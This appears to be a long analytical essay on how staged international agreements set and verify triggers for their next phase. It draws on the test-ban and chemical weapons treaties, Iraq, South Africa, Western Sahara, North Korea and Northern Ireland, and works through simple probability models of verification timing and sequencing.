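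In 1986 Ronald Reagan told Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States would negotiate further limits on nuclear testing if they solved the verification problem first. His administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists monitored an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans monitored a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

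Ifft, who had been deputy head of the American negotiating team in 1974, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that both sides were satisfied with the results. The two presidents signed new verification protocols in June 1990. That September, the Senate Intelligence Committee judged the monitoring sufficient and ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976. Boren (1990) presented these findings in *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*.

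Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to ratification was political, although the usual account, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation repeats, is that the success of the experiment led to ratification. Jimmy Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete test ban instead. Reagan and George H. W. Bush opposed further limits, and a long argument about measuring large explosions helped to postpone them. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had installed its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But some of the evidence comes from the other side. In 1988, a senior Pentagon official who had just left the administration wrote that some in government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on CORRTEX made a complete ban easier to resist.

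The experiment's measurements were also open to dispute. CORRTEX reportedly put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported a seismic reading of 140. An error of that size was within the method's stated accuracy. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded the same year that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX, and calibrating them mainly required data the two governments already had.

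The political account therefore explains more of the delay, though the doubts about measurement were real while the data were missing. In the mid-1980s, both governments came to want an agreed method. Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections, and Reagan needed an answer to Soviet calls for a complete ban. Putting verification in place then took about four years. Soviet monitors measured only two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, and the Americans never measured a Soviet test under the treaty because the Soviet Union had already stopped.

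A forecast of how long verification will take has two parts, the wait until both governments want it and the work that follows. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that they come to want it, and the work then takes four years. The average total is fourteen years, ten of waiting and four of work. A better instrument that halved the work would save two years, while doubling the yearly chance that both governments come to want verification would save five.

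### Ten years late for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to 2012. Negotiators had thought this was more than enough time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination*. Russia finished on 27 September 2017 and the United States in 2023. All eight states that declared stockpiles missed deadlines, although some had planned much shorter delays. The Arms Control Association reported that the first extensions ran to 2008 for South Korea, 2009 for India and 2010 for Libya.

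The delay here came from destroying the weapons, not from inspecting the work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checked the destruction as it proceeded, and by late 2017 it had verified the destruction of 96.3% of declared stockpiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (2017). Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States about 30,000, and most governments cared more about protecting workers and nearby residents than about meeting a deadline. Germany and several civil-society groups helped Russia with risk assessment and public outreach.

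Forecasters could measure progress, but assuming it would continue at the same average rate gave poor estimates. The Moscow Times' *Russia Delays Chemical Weapons Deadline* (2010) reported that Russia had destroyed about 48% of its chemical weapons stockpile by August 2010. At the average pace since 1997, Russia would have finished in late 2024, but it opened more plants and finished seven years earlier. The United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile by 2017, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Celebrating a milestone*. The same method would have put its finish around the beginning of 2020, more than three years too early. The last tenth, stored at two depots in Colorado and Kentucky, took much longer per tonne to destroy than the average.

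Estimates for individual sites were more accurate in the American case. Before the 2012 deadline, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gave current estimates of 2020 and 2023 for the last two depots, and the United States did finish in 2023. Russia's forecast was too cautious. Horner (2015) reported in *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable* that in December 2014 Russia moved its planned finish to the end of 2020. It finished three years early, and a government that has already missed two dates has good reason to choose one it can beat.

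### Revising the estimate after signing

Each year without a finding is evidence that the finding may never come. Suppose Astria begins with even odds between two possibilities: that verification has a 30% chance each year, and that it will never happen. If the first is true, the chance of five empty years in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 17%. If the second is true, five empty years are certain. The probability of "never" is then

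0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17) = 0.86

| Years without a finding | Chance of this if verification has a 30% yearly chance | Probability of "never" | Chance of a finding in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 70% | 59% | 12% |
| 3 | 34% | 74% | 8% |
| 5 | 17% | 86% | 4% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% | 1% |

The result also matters before signing. Astria should value the treaty at about 21, the average of 31.9, if verification has a 30% yearly chance, and 10, if it never comes. An upfront concession of 25 would therefore lose Astria about 4. Using the initial 15% chance of a finding in the next year as *h* in the earlier calculation would overvalue the treaty at 27.2 and make the concession seem worthwhile, because that chance falls with each year without a finding. Astria should give up 25 only if it puts the probability of "never" below about 31%.

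The 86% also depends on which possibilities Astria considered. If it had begun with equal odds on a 30% yearly chance, a 5% yearly chance and "never", five years without a finding would raise "never" to only 51%, because slow progress would explain the lack of a finding almost as well. The chance of a finding in the following ten years would be 24%, compared with 14% when the slow case is left out, so leaving it out makes giving up too early more likely.

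Astria should count only years in which the commission could have declared the trigger met. If the sensor for telling warheads from dummies takes three years to build, those years are not evidence about whether the parties will use it. After five years without a declaration, only two count, so the probability that the trigger will never be met rises from 50% to 67%. Counting all five would raise it to 86%. Chemical weapons are a more extreme case, because no inspector could have certified complete destruction while half the stockpile remained. Tonnes destroyed and plants opened were therefore better evidence than the number of years that had passed.

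Other events can raise the estimate again. Suppose that after five years without verification, Astria and Belmark hold a successful joint trial of the sensor, and that such a trial is four times as likely if verification is coming as it is if verification will never come. The odds on "never" were about 6 to 1 before the trial, and dividing by four makes them about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The factor of four is a judgement, and a government that wants to stay in the agreement will be tempted to choose a larger one. It can limit this by writing down before signing which events would change its estimate, and by how much.

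The testing treaty shows that estimates based only on elapsed time can be badly wrong. By 1986, twelve years after signing, the two-way calculation would have given a 99% chance that verification would never happen. It happened four years later. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance is fixed, but here it changed when the governments' aims changed. Gorbachev's willingness to admit inspectors should have counted for more than the twelve years without verification.

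### What the evidence leaves out

Thirty-four peace agreements are a small sample, and the number similar to any new one is much smaller. If a drafter finds five close comparisons and verification came within ten years in three of them, the estimated chance of verification within ten years is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Counting provisions instead of agreements does not help much, because provisions in the same agreement tend to succeed or fail together. The matrix also covers only comprehensive accords, and many staged agreements are more like the partial deals it leaves out.

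Drafters often rely on the cases they have read about, such as Northern Ireland's long delay over disarmament, and people write more about failures than about agreements that went to plan. Suppose verification came in ten of twenty agreements, and nine of the failures but only three of the successes became well known. A drafter who counted the well-known cases would find a success rate of 25% instead of 50%. The testing treaty and the chemical weapons convention have a different bias. Verification came late in both, so they don't help estimate how often it never comes.

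The record leaves out agreements that nobody signed. Some negotiators may have walked away because they could see that verification would fail. The signed agreements would then be easier cases than the average proposal, and estimates based on them would be too optimistic for a hard case. But a party that prefers the interim stage may sign because it expects verification to produce no finding, which would make the estimates too pessimistic for parties that both want to finish. Signed agreements alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

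Because the evidence is so thin, Astria would do well to check how much its decision depends on the estimate. An interim stage that never ended would be worth 10 to Astria, so if it concedes less than 10 upfront, it will be better off than with no agreement, however long verification takes.

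## Writing the test that opens the next stage

The yearly chance of verification, *h*, depends partly on which trigger the drafters choose, because some triggers are much easier to meet than others. In the missile treaty, the trigger is a finding that both states' lists of missiles are complete. Astria and Belmark could agree to that wording while disagreeing about what would satisfy it.

### What a trigger has to settle

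Drafters have to decide what the certifier must find. "The lists are complete" means that Belmark has no missiles except those it listed. A narrower test would require inspectors to visit every listed base and find the stated number of missiles. Inspectors could do this in a few months, but Belmark could pass the test while hiding 50 more missiles in a tunnel.

They also have to decide how sure the certifier must be. In the version of the treaty with an embargo, suppose that lifting it while Belmark still hides missiles would cost Astria 30. Keeping it when Belmark has none would cost the two states 10 in lost trade, of which Astria bears 2. If *p* is the probability that Belmark is hiding missiles, lifting the embargo is better for the two states together when

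p × 30 < (1 − p) × 10

which means when *p* is below 25%. Astria, counting only its own losses, would wait until *p* fell to about 6%. If the treaty leaves the standard open, whoever applies it will choose the one that suits them.

The treaty should also specify who must produce the evidence. Gaps in Belmark's records count against it if it must prove that its list is complete, but help it if the commission must find a missing missile.

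The voting rule matters as much as the standard. The commission has three members and must be unanimous. Suppose each member, judging independently, would accept complete lists 80% of the time and incomplete ones 20% of the time. A unanimous vote would then approve complete lists 51% of the time and incomplete ones about 1% of the time. A majority vote would approve them 90% and 10% of the time. Unanimity therefore prevents nearly all false findings but also blocks about half the true ones. Majority voting would also remove Belmark's veto. If Belmark's member always refused, the other two would still approve complete lists 64% of the time.

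Drafters can avoid a vote if the trigger is something anyone can observe, like the signing of the Dayton accords. This is harder when the trigger depends on something that can be hidden, such as a missile.

### The completeness problem

Inspectors can confirm what a state has declared, but they cannot prove that it has declared everything. When they cannot visit every site, even confirming the declaration is only probabilistic.

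Suppose Belmark declares 100 sites and inspectors visit 30, chosen at random. If one site holds forbidden missiles, they have a 30% chance of visiting it. If five sites do, the chance of missing all five is

(70/100) × (69/99) × (68/98) × (67/97) × (66/96) = 0.16

Each fraction is the chance that one more violating site is among the 70 that the inspectors skip. The inspectors therefore find at least one of the five violating sites about 84% of the time.

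| Sites with violations | Chance of finding at least one, 30 visits | Chance of finding at least one, 60 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Inspectors need 45 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation if there are five, and 95 visits if there is only one. Random visits work well against cheating spread over many sites, so drafters can avoid many inspections by first agreeing how large a violation must be to matter. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise a violation when they see one and Belmark cannot move missiles out of their way.

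They also apply only to declared sites. Suppose Astria thinks there is a 20% chance that Belmark has missiles at a site it never declared. Inspectors visit all 100 declared sites and find nothing wrong. They would have found nothing wrong in either case, so the probability is still 20%.

To lower the chance that missiles are hidden, they have to look elsewhere. If a search would find hidden missiles half the time and it finds nothing, the chance falls from 20% to 11%. A second such search reduces it to 6% and a third to 3%. It never reaches zero, and in practice it falls more slowly, because a site hidden from one satellite is probably hidden from the next one too. More inspectors are little help if they don't know where to go. Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspections in Iraq, told the Security Council in March 2003 that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than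 twice as many inspectors (CNN transcript, 2003).

Production records can also limit the doubt. If Belmark's only missile factory could have built at most 210 missiles, and inspectors can account for 208, no more than two can be hidden anywhere. The method needs records that Belmark could not easily have forged and a reason to believe there was no second factory.

### Iraq: a finding that never came

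After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the conditions for ending the embargo on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil. The Council had to approve a compensation programme and agree that Iraq had "completed all actions" required of it on disarmament. Those actions covered all chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, the plants that made them, and any material usable in nuclear weapons.

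Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held, and the Secretary-General had 45 days to submit a plan. Under that plan, Iraq would surrender its chemical and biological weapons and destroy its missiles under supervision within 45 days of the Council's approval. But the resolution set no end date for the embargo and did not specify how much evidence would be enough, and any permanent member could prevent the Council from agreeing.

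The same resolution set a much looser test for the restrictions on goods going into Iraq. The Council would review them every sixty days in the light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". It could grant partial relief, but it did not promise Iraq any in return for a particular step.

Iraq then made the stricter test far harder to meet. By its own later account, it secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present, along with most of the documents. It also hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document of UNMOVIC, the UN's second inspection commission for Iraq, describes the difficulty its predecessor, UNSCOM, had in working out how much Iraq had destroyed, particularly of liquids and powders that leave little to count.

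Inspectors in Iraq found ingenious substitutes for the missing records. To check how many missile engines Iraq had destroyed, UNSCOM compared the estimated weight of the parts with the weight of the ingots and scrap that Iraq could show. Inspectors thought they could account for 500 missing bombs by finding the tail sections that had held the bombs' parachutes.

By 1999, UN inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported and had supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. These figures come from Amorim (1999), *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, the report of an expert group that the Security Council had asked how to restart inspections. The experts concluded that most of the prohibited programmes were gone. However, Iraq still could not account for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard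 agent, and UNSCOM had not accepted its declaration on biological weapons. Several of the chemical totals also depended on Iraq's own declarations, so a match between the totals and the remains did not show that the totals were right.

The panel repeated the inspectors' earlier observation that some uncertainty was inevitable and that how much to accept was "a policy judgement". The trigger had left that judgement to the Council's members, who disagreed about it.

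Nuclear disarmament went better. The IAEA (2003) reported no unresolved issues as of December 1998, though the Arms Control Association notes that the agency cautioned it could not be absolutely certain that nothing was hidden. Because the export embargo would end only after Iraq completed every required action, resolving the nuclear issues alone brought no relief.

In 1999 the Council tried to repair the test with Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and required a list of remaining tasks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Reestablishing UN Security Council Weapons Inspections in Iraq* quotes the resolution's requirement that the tasks be "clearly defined and precise" and form "the governing standard of Iraqi compliance". UNMOVIC understood this as protecting Iraq from demands for new evidence once it had supplied what the inspectors first requested.

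Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By March 2003, two weeks before a coalition led by the United States invaded, UNMOVIC had grouped about 100 open issues into 29 clusters and suggested how Iraq could resolve each. UNMOVIC found it fairly easy to describe an issue precisely, but often hard to list every kind of evidence that would settle it.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed almost all its prohibited chemical weapons in 1991. It recovered a small number of old munitions in 2004. That October its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate he believed no stocks remained but could not definitively answer some questions about them, RFE/RL reported. Investigators could not prove that nothing was hidden even with an occupying army in control of the country, so a trigger that required such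 proof would have been impossible to meet.

The wording was one reason the finding never came, and Iraq's conduct was another. Iraq lied about its biological weapons for four years and then obstructed inspections, which gave governments good reason to doubt its other declarations. A better test could have shown that the old stockpile was probably gone. But the Iraq Survey Group also found that Saddam Hussein intended to resume chemical weapons work after sanctions, and a better test could not have changed that intention.

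### South Africa: a finding with one question left open

South Africa also destroyed its weapons before any inspector could watch. It had built six nuclear devices and was working on a seventh when the government stopped production in November 1989. By 6 September 1991, it had removed and melted down the highly enriched uranium that makes such devices explode. Ten days later it signed an agreement that placed all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection but did not require it to reveal that it had once had weapons.

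In 1992, inspectors reported in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* that they had "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The inspectors had already visited a site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests but never held one. They took samples and found no evidence of testing, but their report does not mention the shafts. An audit later concluded that all the enriched uranium from the weapons was already under inspection in 1991. The 1992 finding about the inventory was therefore accurate, but it covered uranium and did not establish whether South Africa had built weapons.

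The IAEA then examined the weapons programme itself, at the government's invitation. According to the agency's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors visited every facility they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. They compared the serial numbers on surviving components with the log books in which engineers had recorded how they built each device.

The most useful evidence was the operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium. Only uranium-235, a small part of natural uranium, is useful for a bomb of this type. The amount of uranium-235 that entered the plant had to equal the amount that left in enriched uranium and waste, apart from losses inside the plant. If South Africa had hidden some of the enriched uranium, the accounts would not balance.

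At first the figures did not match. The South African plant had measured its waste carelessly because managers thought it had little financial value. Inspectors went through thousands of records, some dating from the 1970s, although the rules required a country to keep them for only five years. Using these records, they reduced the gap to what they considered normal error. They also calculated separately how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

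A second plant still had an unexplained difference, which the IAEA left for later inspections because the plant had been designed to produce low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. No one had records of the natural and depleted uranium that had gone into the weapons programme either. The inspectors still concluded that they had "no indication" that any sensitive parts of the programme remained usable. South Africa had given them a standing invitation to return to any site connected with the programme.

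The South African case differed from Iraq's in several ways. South Africa had decided to disarm before inspections began and wanted to be believed. It had destroyed most of its secret weapons documents by the day before de Klerk's announcement, but it still had the uranium accounts. The IAEA could report that the evidence was consistent with the declaration without having to claim that nothing was hidden. The agency was also reporting under an inspection agreement, so no embargo depended on how it worded its findings.

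The type of weapon also mattered. Enriching uranium requires a large plant, which leaves records of what went in and came out. The Amorim panel pointed out that a state can produce biological agents quickly with simple equipment that also has civilian uses. Iraq provides the best evidence that this difference mattered. The IAEA resolved the nuclear questions there despite years of concealment, but UNSCOM could not resolve the biological ones. South Africa ended its chemical and biological programmes without international verification, so drafters should be cautious about using its nuclear case as a model for things that leave fewer traces.

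### Western Sahara: a list that decided the result

In Western Sahara, a referendum on the territory's future could be held only after officials had identified who was entitled to vote. Morocco claims the territory, and the Polisario Front has sought independence for it since Spain, the colonial power, left in 1976. In 1988 both accepted a UN plan for the inhabitants to choose between independence and joining Morocco. A ceasefire began in 1991, and a UN mission, MINURSO, arrived to monitor it and organise the vote, which was planned for 1992.

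Voter identification in Western Sahara never produced a list that both sides accepted. It ended in mass appeals, and the referendum did not take place because of disagreements over eligibility, according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

The dispute was hard to settle because the outcome would largely depend on who could vote. If most people from one group would vote the same way, a ruling on who belonged to that group would nearly decide the result. Each side therefore had reason to fight over every category of voter. Filing an appeal also takes much less work than hearing one. If 100,000 people appealed and ten panels each heard ten cases a day for 200 days a year, the hearings would take five years.

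Delay hurt Polisario more than it hurt Morocco. Morocco controlled most of the territory, so it lost little while the referendum was delayed. Polisario had stopped fighting in return for a vote that was never held, and hostilities resumed in 2020.

The Council eventually moved away from the referendum without any finding that identification had failed. In October 2025, it renewed the mission for a year and referred to Morocco's 2007 proposal for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for negotiations (UN, 2025). A year later, the United States proposed making that plan the only basis and removing the word "Referendum" from the mission's name. On 30 October 2026, eleven members voted for the American text, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian text extending the mission unchanged for another year won only three votes (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Sahara occidental*, 2026).

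The mandate expired the next day, after 35 years. According to allAfrica's *Western Sahara*, the Secretary-General said that the mission's departure did not end the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination and that his envoy would continue to seek a settlement. The promise of a vote therefore still stands, although the procedure for identifying voters and the mission that was to organise the vote have both ended.

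### Choosing something the parties can settle

In all three cases, the choice was between a trigger that captured what the parties cared about and one they could settle without an argument. The Council cared whether Iraq was disarmed, which nobody could prove. It could have checked whether Iraq had, for a year, admitted inspectors to every site they named, but a state with a well-hidden stockpile might pass that test. In Western Sahara, a fixed list of names from an old census would have been quick to check, but it would have excluded people with a real claim to vote.

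Good drafting can narrow the gap. In South Africa, the IAEA and the government had to agree on what would make the two test shafts "useless". They decided that the shafts would be useless once restoring them was harder or more expensive than building new ones. Workers filled the shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete while inspectors watched, and within weeks the inspectors declared that the condition had been met. The definition addressed the main concern, that South Africa might keep a shortcut to a nuclear test. The inspectors used a similar standard for weapon parts, where one sign of destruction was that rebuilding a part would be no faster or cheaper than designing a new one.

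Astria and Belmark could do the same with their warhead sensor by agreeing to a blind trial with 60 objects, some of them dummies, in which the sensor must identify at least 57 correctly. Both governments can read the score, whereas they could argue over whether the sensor "works". A sensor that is right 98% of the time would pass about 97% of such trials, while one that is right 85% of the time would pass fewer than 2%. They still have to agree which dummies to use, because a sensor that recognises crude dummies may fail on the ones a determined cheat would build.

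Not every condition can be rewritten like this. Progress in "preparedness", one of Finke's candidate criteria for relaxing limits on AI, has no obvious score, and neither does the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remains in peaceful activities. For such conditions, the parties can still agree on a list of tasks, the evidence that will show whether each is done, and how many small gaps the certifier may accept. Before signing, they can test the wording by giving one lawyer from each side the same invented file of evidence. If the lawyers disagree about whether it meets the trigger, the certifier will probably find it hard to decide too.

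### Do loose tests invite cheating?

If a test accepts gaps, a party can hide something inside them. If the commission will overlook two missing missiles, Belmark can keep two. But a very strict test can also encourage cheating, because it gives an honest party so little chance of passing.

Suppose the next stage is worth 40 to Belmark and keeping hidden missiles is worth 10. Belmark's incentive not to cheat depends on how much more likely it is to pass if it is honest than if it cheats.

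| Test | Chance of passing if honest | Chance of passing if cheating | What honesty is worth to Belmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires near-certainty | 5% | 0% | 2 |
| Accepts small gaps | 90% | 30% | 24 |
| Accepts almost anything | 100% | 95% | 2 |

The middle test is the only one under which honesty is worth more than the 10 from cheating. Under the strictest test, Belmark will probably fail whatever it does, so it may as well keep the missiles. The objection holds for the third test, and drafters who are eager to finish can easily end up writing that one instead of the second. Gaps are best judged by how much they would help a cheat. Two missing missiles out of 819 are a small gap, but a biological programme without a credible account of its past is a large one. If the Council had accepted Iraq's word in 1994, it would have certified a state that was still hiding such a programme.

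The parties can also deal with remaining doubts after the stage opens. The Amorim panel proposed handling the unresolved questions about Iraq through a stronger system of permanent monitoring, and suggested making that monitoring more intrusive the more questions Iraq left unresolved. An honest state could then earn lighter inspections by producing better evidence, while a state that had kept banned items would have to hide them from inspectors year after year.

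A weakness of this solution is that it relies on the monitored state continuing to allow access after it has received what it wanted. Inspectors were already out of Iraq when the panel reported, and they stayed out for more than three and a half years even with sanctions in force. If the Council had lifted the embargo first, it would have had less to offer Iraq in return for letting them back.

The parties should therefore accept less doubt when the next stage is harder to undo. If Astria lifts an embargo too early, it can reimpose it, though with some loss. If it destroys 150 missiles and then discovers that Belmark kept its own, it may need years to rebuild its arsenal, so it is worth waiting longer to meet a stricter standard.

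## Ordering what each side gives

Whether a step can be undone also affects who is willing to take it first. In the version of the missile treaty with an embargo, Belmark has to destroy 150 missiles and Astria has to lift the embargo. Belmark wants the embargo lifted first, because it will have little left to bargain with once the missiles are destroyed. Astria wants the missiles destroyed first, because the embargo is its main means of pressure. If each step requires a finding that the other side has already acted, neither step can happen, even if both governments are ready.

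### Why both sides wait

Suppose destroying the missiles costs Belmark 20 and is worth 40 to Astria, while lifting the embargo costs Astria 15 and is worth 35 to Belmark. If both act, Belmark gains 15 and Astria gains 25. If Belmark acts and Astria then keeps the embargo, Belmark loses 20. Belmark will therefore go first only if *q*, the chance that Astria follows, is high enough that

q × 15 > (1 − q) × 20

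which means above 57%. The same calculation for Astria gives about 38%. If Belmark puts the chance at 50% and Astria puts it at 30%, neither will move, even though both would gain from the exchange and neither may intend to cheat.

On these numbers, Astria should go first because it needs less trust to do so. Governments seldom decide the order this way, partly because going first can look like weakness at home.

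A certifier doesn't solve the problem. The commission can confirm that Belmark has destroyed its missiles, but it cannot make Astria respond.

### Ways out of the deadlock

If both steps take effect at the same moment, neither side has to go first. This is hard to arrange when Astria can lift an embargo with a signature but Belmark needs months to destroy 150 missiles. Astria can partly solve this by passing the law in advance and having it take effect when the commission reports. The EU did something similar under the JCPOA, adopting the legal acts that lifted its sanctions three months before the IAEA's finding brought them into effect. Iran still had to do the physical work first but did not have to negotiate again afterwards.

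Smaller slices reduce what each side risks. If Belmark destroys 15 missiles at a time and Astria lifts a tenth of the embargo in return, Belmark risks 2 instead of 20. Astria has a reason to keep its word, because if it withheld its first step, it would save 1.5 but lose nine more exchanges worth 2.5 each. That reason disappears at the last exchange unless finishing brings a benefit of its own, as in the chip game. The hold-up problem also remains if the early slices are the valuable ones. Slicing creates more occasions for dispute, too. If each of ten exchanges has a 90% chance of going smoothly, all ten will go smoothly only 35% of the time.

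The parties can also deposit what they owe with a third party. Belmark could ship its missiles to a locked store in a neutral country, and Astria could pay Belmark's frozen assets into an account there. The neutral country would release the deposits once both had arrived, or return one side's deposit if the other failed to deliver. This works for money and weapons but not for inspections, because inspectors cannot give back what they have learned.

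Reversible steps make it easier to begin. If Astria suspends the embargo instead of repealing it, and would lose only 3 if it had to reimpose it, Astria can go first even if the chance that Belmark follows is only 11%. But a concession that is easy to withdraw is worth less to the side receiving it. If Belmark sees a 40% chance that the embargo will return once its missiles are gone, the expected benefit falls from 35 to 21, barely more than the missiles are worth to it. So Astria would have to make the suspension permanent just as Belmark takes a step that Belmark cannot undo.

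### North Korea: inspections that waited for a reactor

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, ending the crisis over North Korea's refusal to let the IAEA investigate its undeclared plutonium. In 1992, IAEA inspectors had found that their measurements did not match North Korea's declaration, and had asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste.

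Either side could reverse its early obligations. North Korea shut down its small reactor at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger ones, and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. It also agreed to store the reactor's spent fuel without extracting the plutonium. The United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. An international consortium, KEDO, would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003.

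Full inspection was due later. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium after a significant part of the reactor project was complete but before KEDO delivered the key nuclear components. It would dismantle its old reactors only when the new ones were finished.

Both sides had reasons to accept this order. North Korea had few bargaining assets, and one was doubt about how much plutonium it had already produced. If inspectors had resolved that doubt in 1995, the United States would have had less reason to finish a $4 billion project. The United States saw future production as the greater danger. North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but the spent fuel held enough for several more, and the unfinished reactors could have produced far more every year. Inspectors could still examine the waste sites later.

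The weakness was tying inspection to a construction schedule. Republicans who opposed the deal won control of Congress within weeks, and the oil often came late. KEDO did not begin significant spending on the reactors until 2000 or pour the first concrete until August 2002. The IAEA expected its investigation to take three to four years, and the key components were due around 2005, so the George W. Bush administration wanted inspections to begin at once. North Korea replied that inspections were not yet due. The agreement specified when North Korea had to be in full compliance but not when the work leading up to it had to start. The negotiators could have avoided this argument by counting back from the delivery date to set a start date.

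In October 2002 an American delegation told North Korea that the United States knew about its programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The Americans believed the North Koreans had admitted to the programme, but North Korea later denied this, and specialists still disagree about how advanced the programme was. The oil shipments stopped in December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and on 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

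The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, a substantial result for an interim stage. But the two sides could quickly abandon the deal because it relied on the same reversible steps that had made it possible to sign, and they undid most of those steps within about three months. The exception was the two larger reactors, which had deteriorated so badly during the freeze that North Korea never finished them.

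### The Six-Party Talks: an argument about which phase

The next attempt involved the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 they adopted the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action", and in 2007 they applied it by dividing the steps into phases. In the first, North Korea would shut its Yongbyon nuclear plant and readmit inspectors in return for 50,000 tons of oil. In the second, it would disable the plant and declare all its nuclear programmes in return for further aid worth 950,000 tons of oil and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Dismantling would follow in a third phase.

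The pairing worked for about a year. North Korea closed the reactor in July 2007 and carried out most of the disabling steps, slowing down when aid was late. It handed over its declaration on 26 June 2008 and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras the next day.

The United States then said it would not take North Korea off the list until the two had agreed how inspectors would check the declaration. The second phase of the 2007 agreement did not include a verification protocol, and Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, acknowledged that Washington had moved verification from the third phase to the second. North Korea said it had done its part, and in August it stopped disabling the plant.

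In October 2008 the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, returned from Pyongyang believing North Korea had agreed to let inspectors take samples. The United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 11 October. A month later North Korea said it had accepted only site visits, documents and interviews. Sampling was the most important method because it could show how much plutonium the reactor had produced, a question open since 1992. A meeting in Beijing that December ended without a written protocol on verification. North Korea left the talks in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a second nuclear device in May.

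The United States could reasonably object that a declaration nobody can check is worth little, and North Korea that the United States was asking for something new in return for a step it had already promised. The 2007 negotiators could have put the method of checking in the same phase as the declaration. North Korea might then have refused to sign, but the United States would have learned this before making concessions in return for the declaration. North Korea might also have refused sampling in the third phase, since it had resisted similar scrutiny since 1993.

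### Northern Ireland: five years past the target

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a government in which unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Sinn Féin, one of the nationalist parties, was the political ally of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which still had its weapons. The parties promised to use any influence they had to get all paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums on the agreement, which meant by 22 May 2000.

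The Good Friday Agreement did not say whether disarmament had to begin before Sinn Féin took office. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, gave the Ulster Unionist leader, David Trimble, a letter saying that it should begin straight away, but the letter was not part of the agreement. Sinn Féin argued that its ministers owed their places to voters and that the IRA had signed nothing. Meanwhile, paramilitary prisoners were being released on a two-year timetable that required their groups to maintain ceasefires but not to disarm. Unionists could not take that concession back, so a place in government was the main thing they could still withhold.

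For a year and a half, David Trimble's Ulster Unionists refused to enter government with Sinn Féin until the IRA began to disarm. Trimble then agreed to go first, and his party entered government on 2 December 1999. At the end of January, the independent commission on disarmament reported that it had no information on when the IRA would start disarming. Britain suspended the new institutions on 11 February 2000, after ten weeks.

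A smaller, reversible step restarted the process. In May 2000 the IRA offered to let two outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps repeatedly and confirm that the weapons were still there. They were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a South African politician who had helped negotiate the end of apartheid. The IRA kept its weapons but could not easily use those in the inspected dumps without being found out. The institutions resumed on 30 May, and the British and Irish governments moved the target to June 2001.

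The IRA missed that date too. Trimble resigned as first minister on 1 July, and Britain twice suspended the institutions for one day, which under the rules gave the parties another six weeks to find a solution. The IRA carried out its first act of disarmament in October 2001 and a second in April 2002. In October 2002, after police investigated an alleged republican spy ring at the seat of government, Britain suspended the institutions for a fourth time, and they did not return until May 2007.

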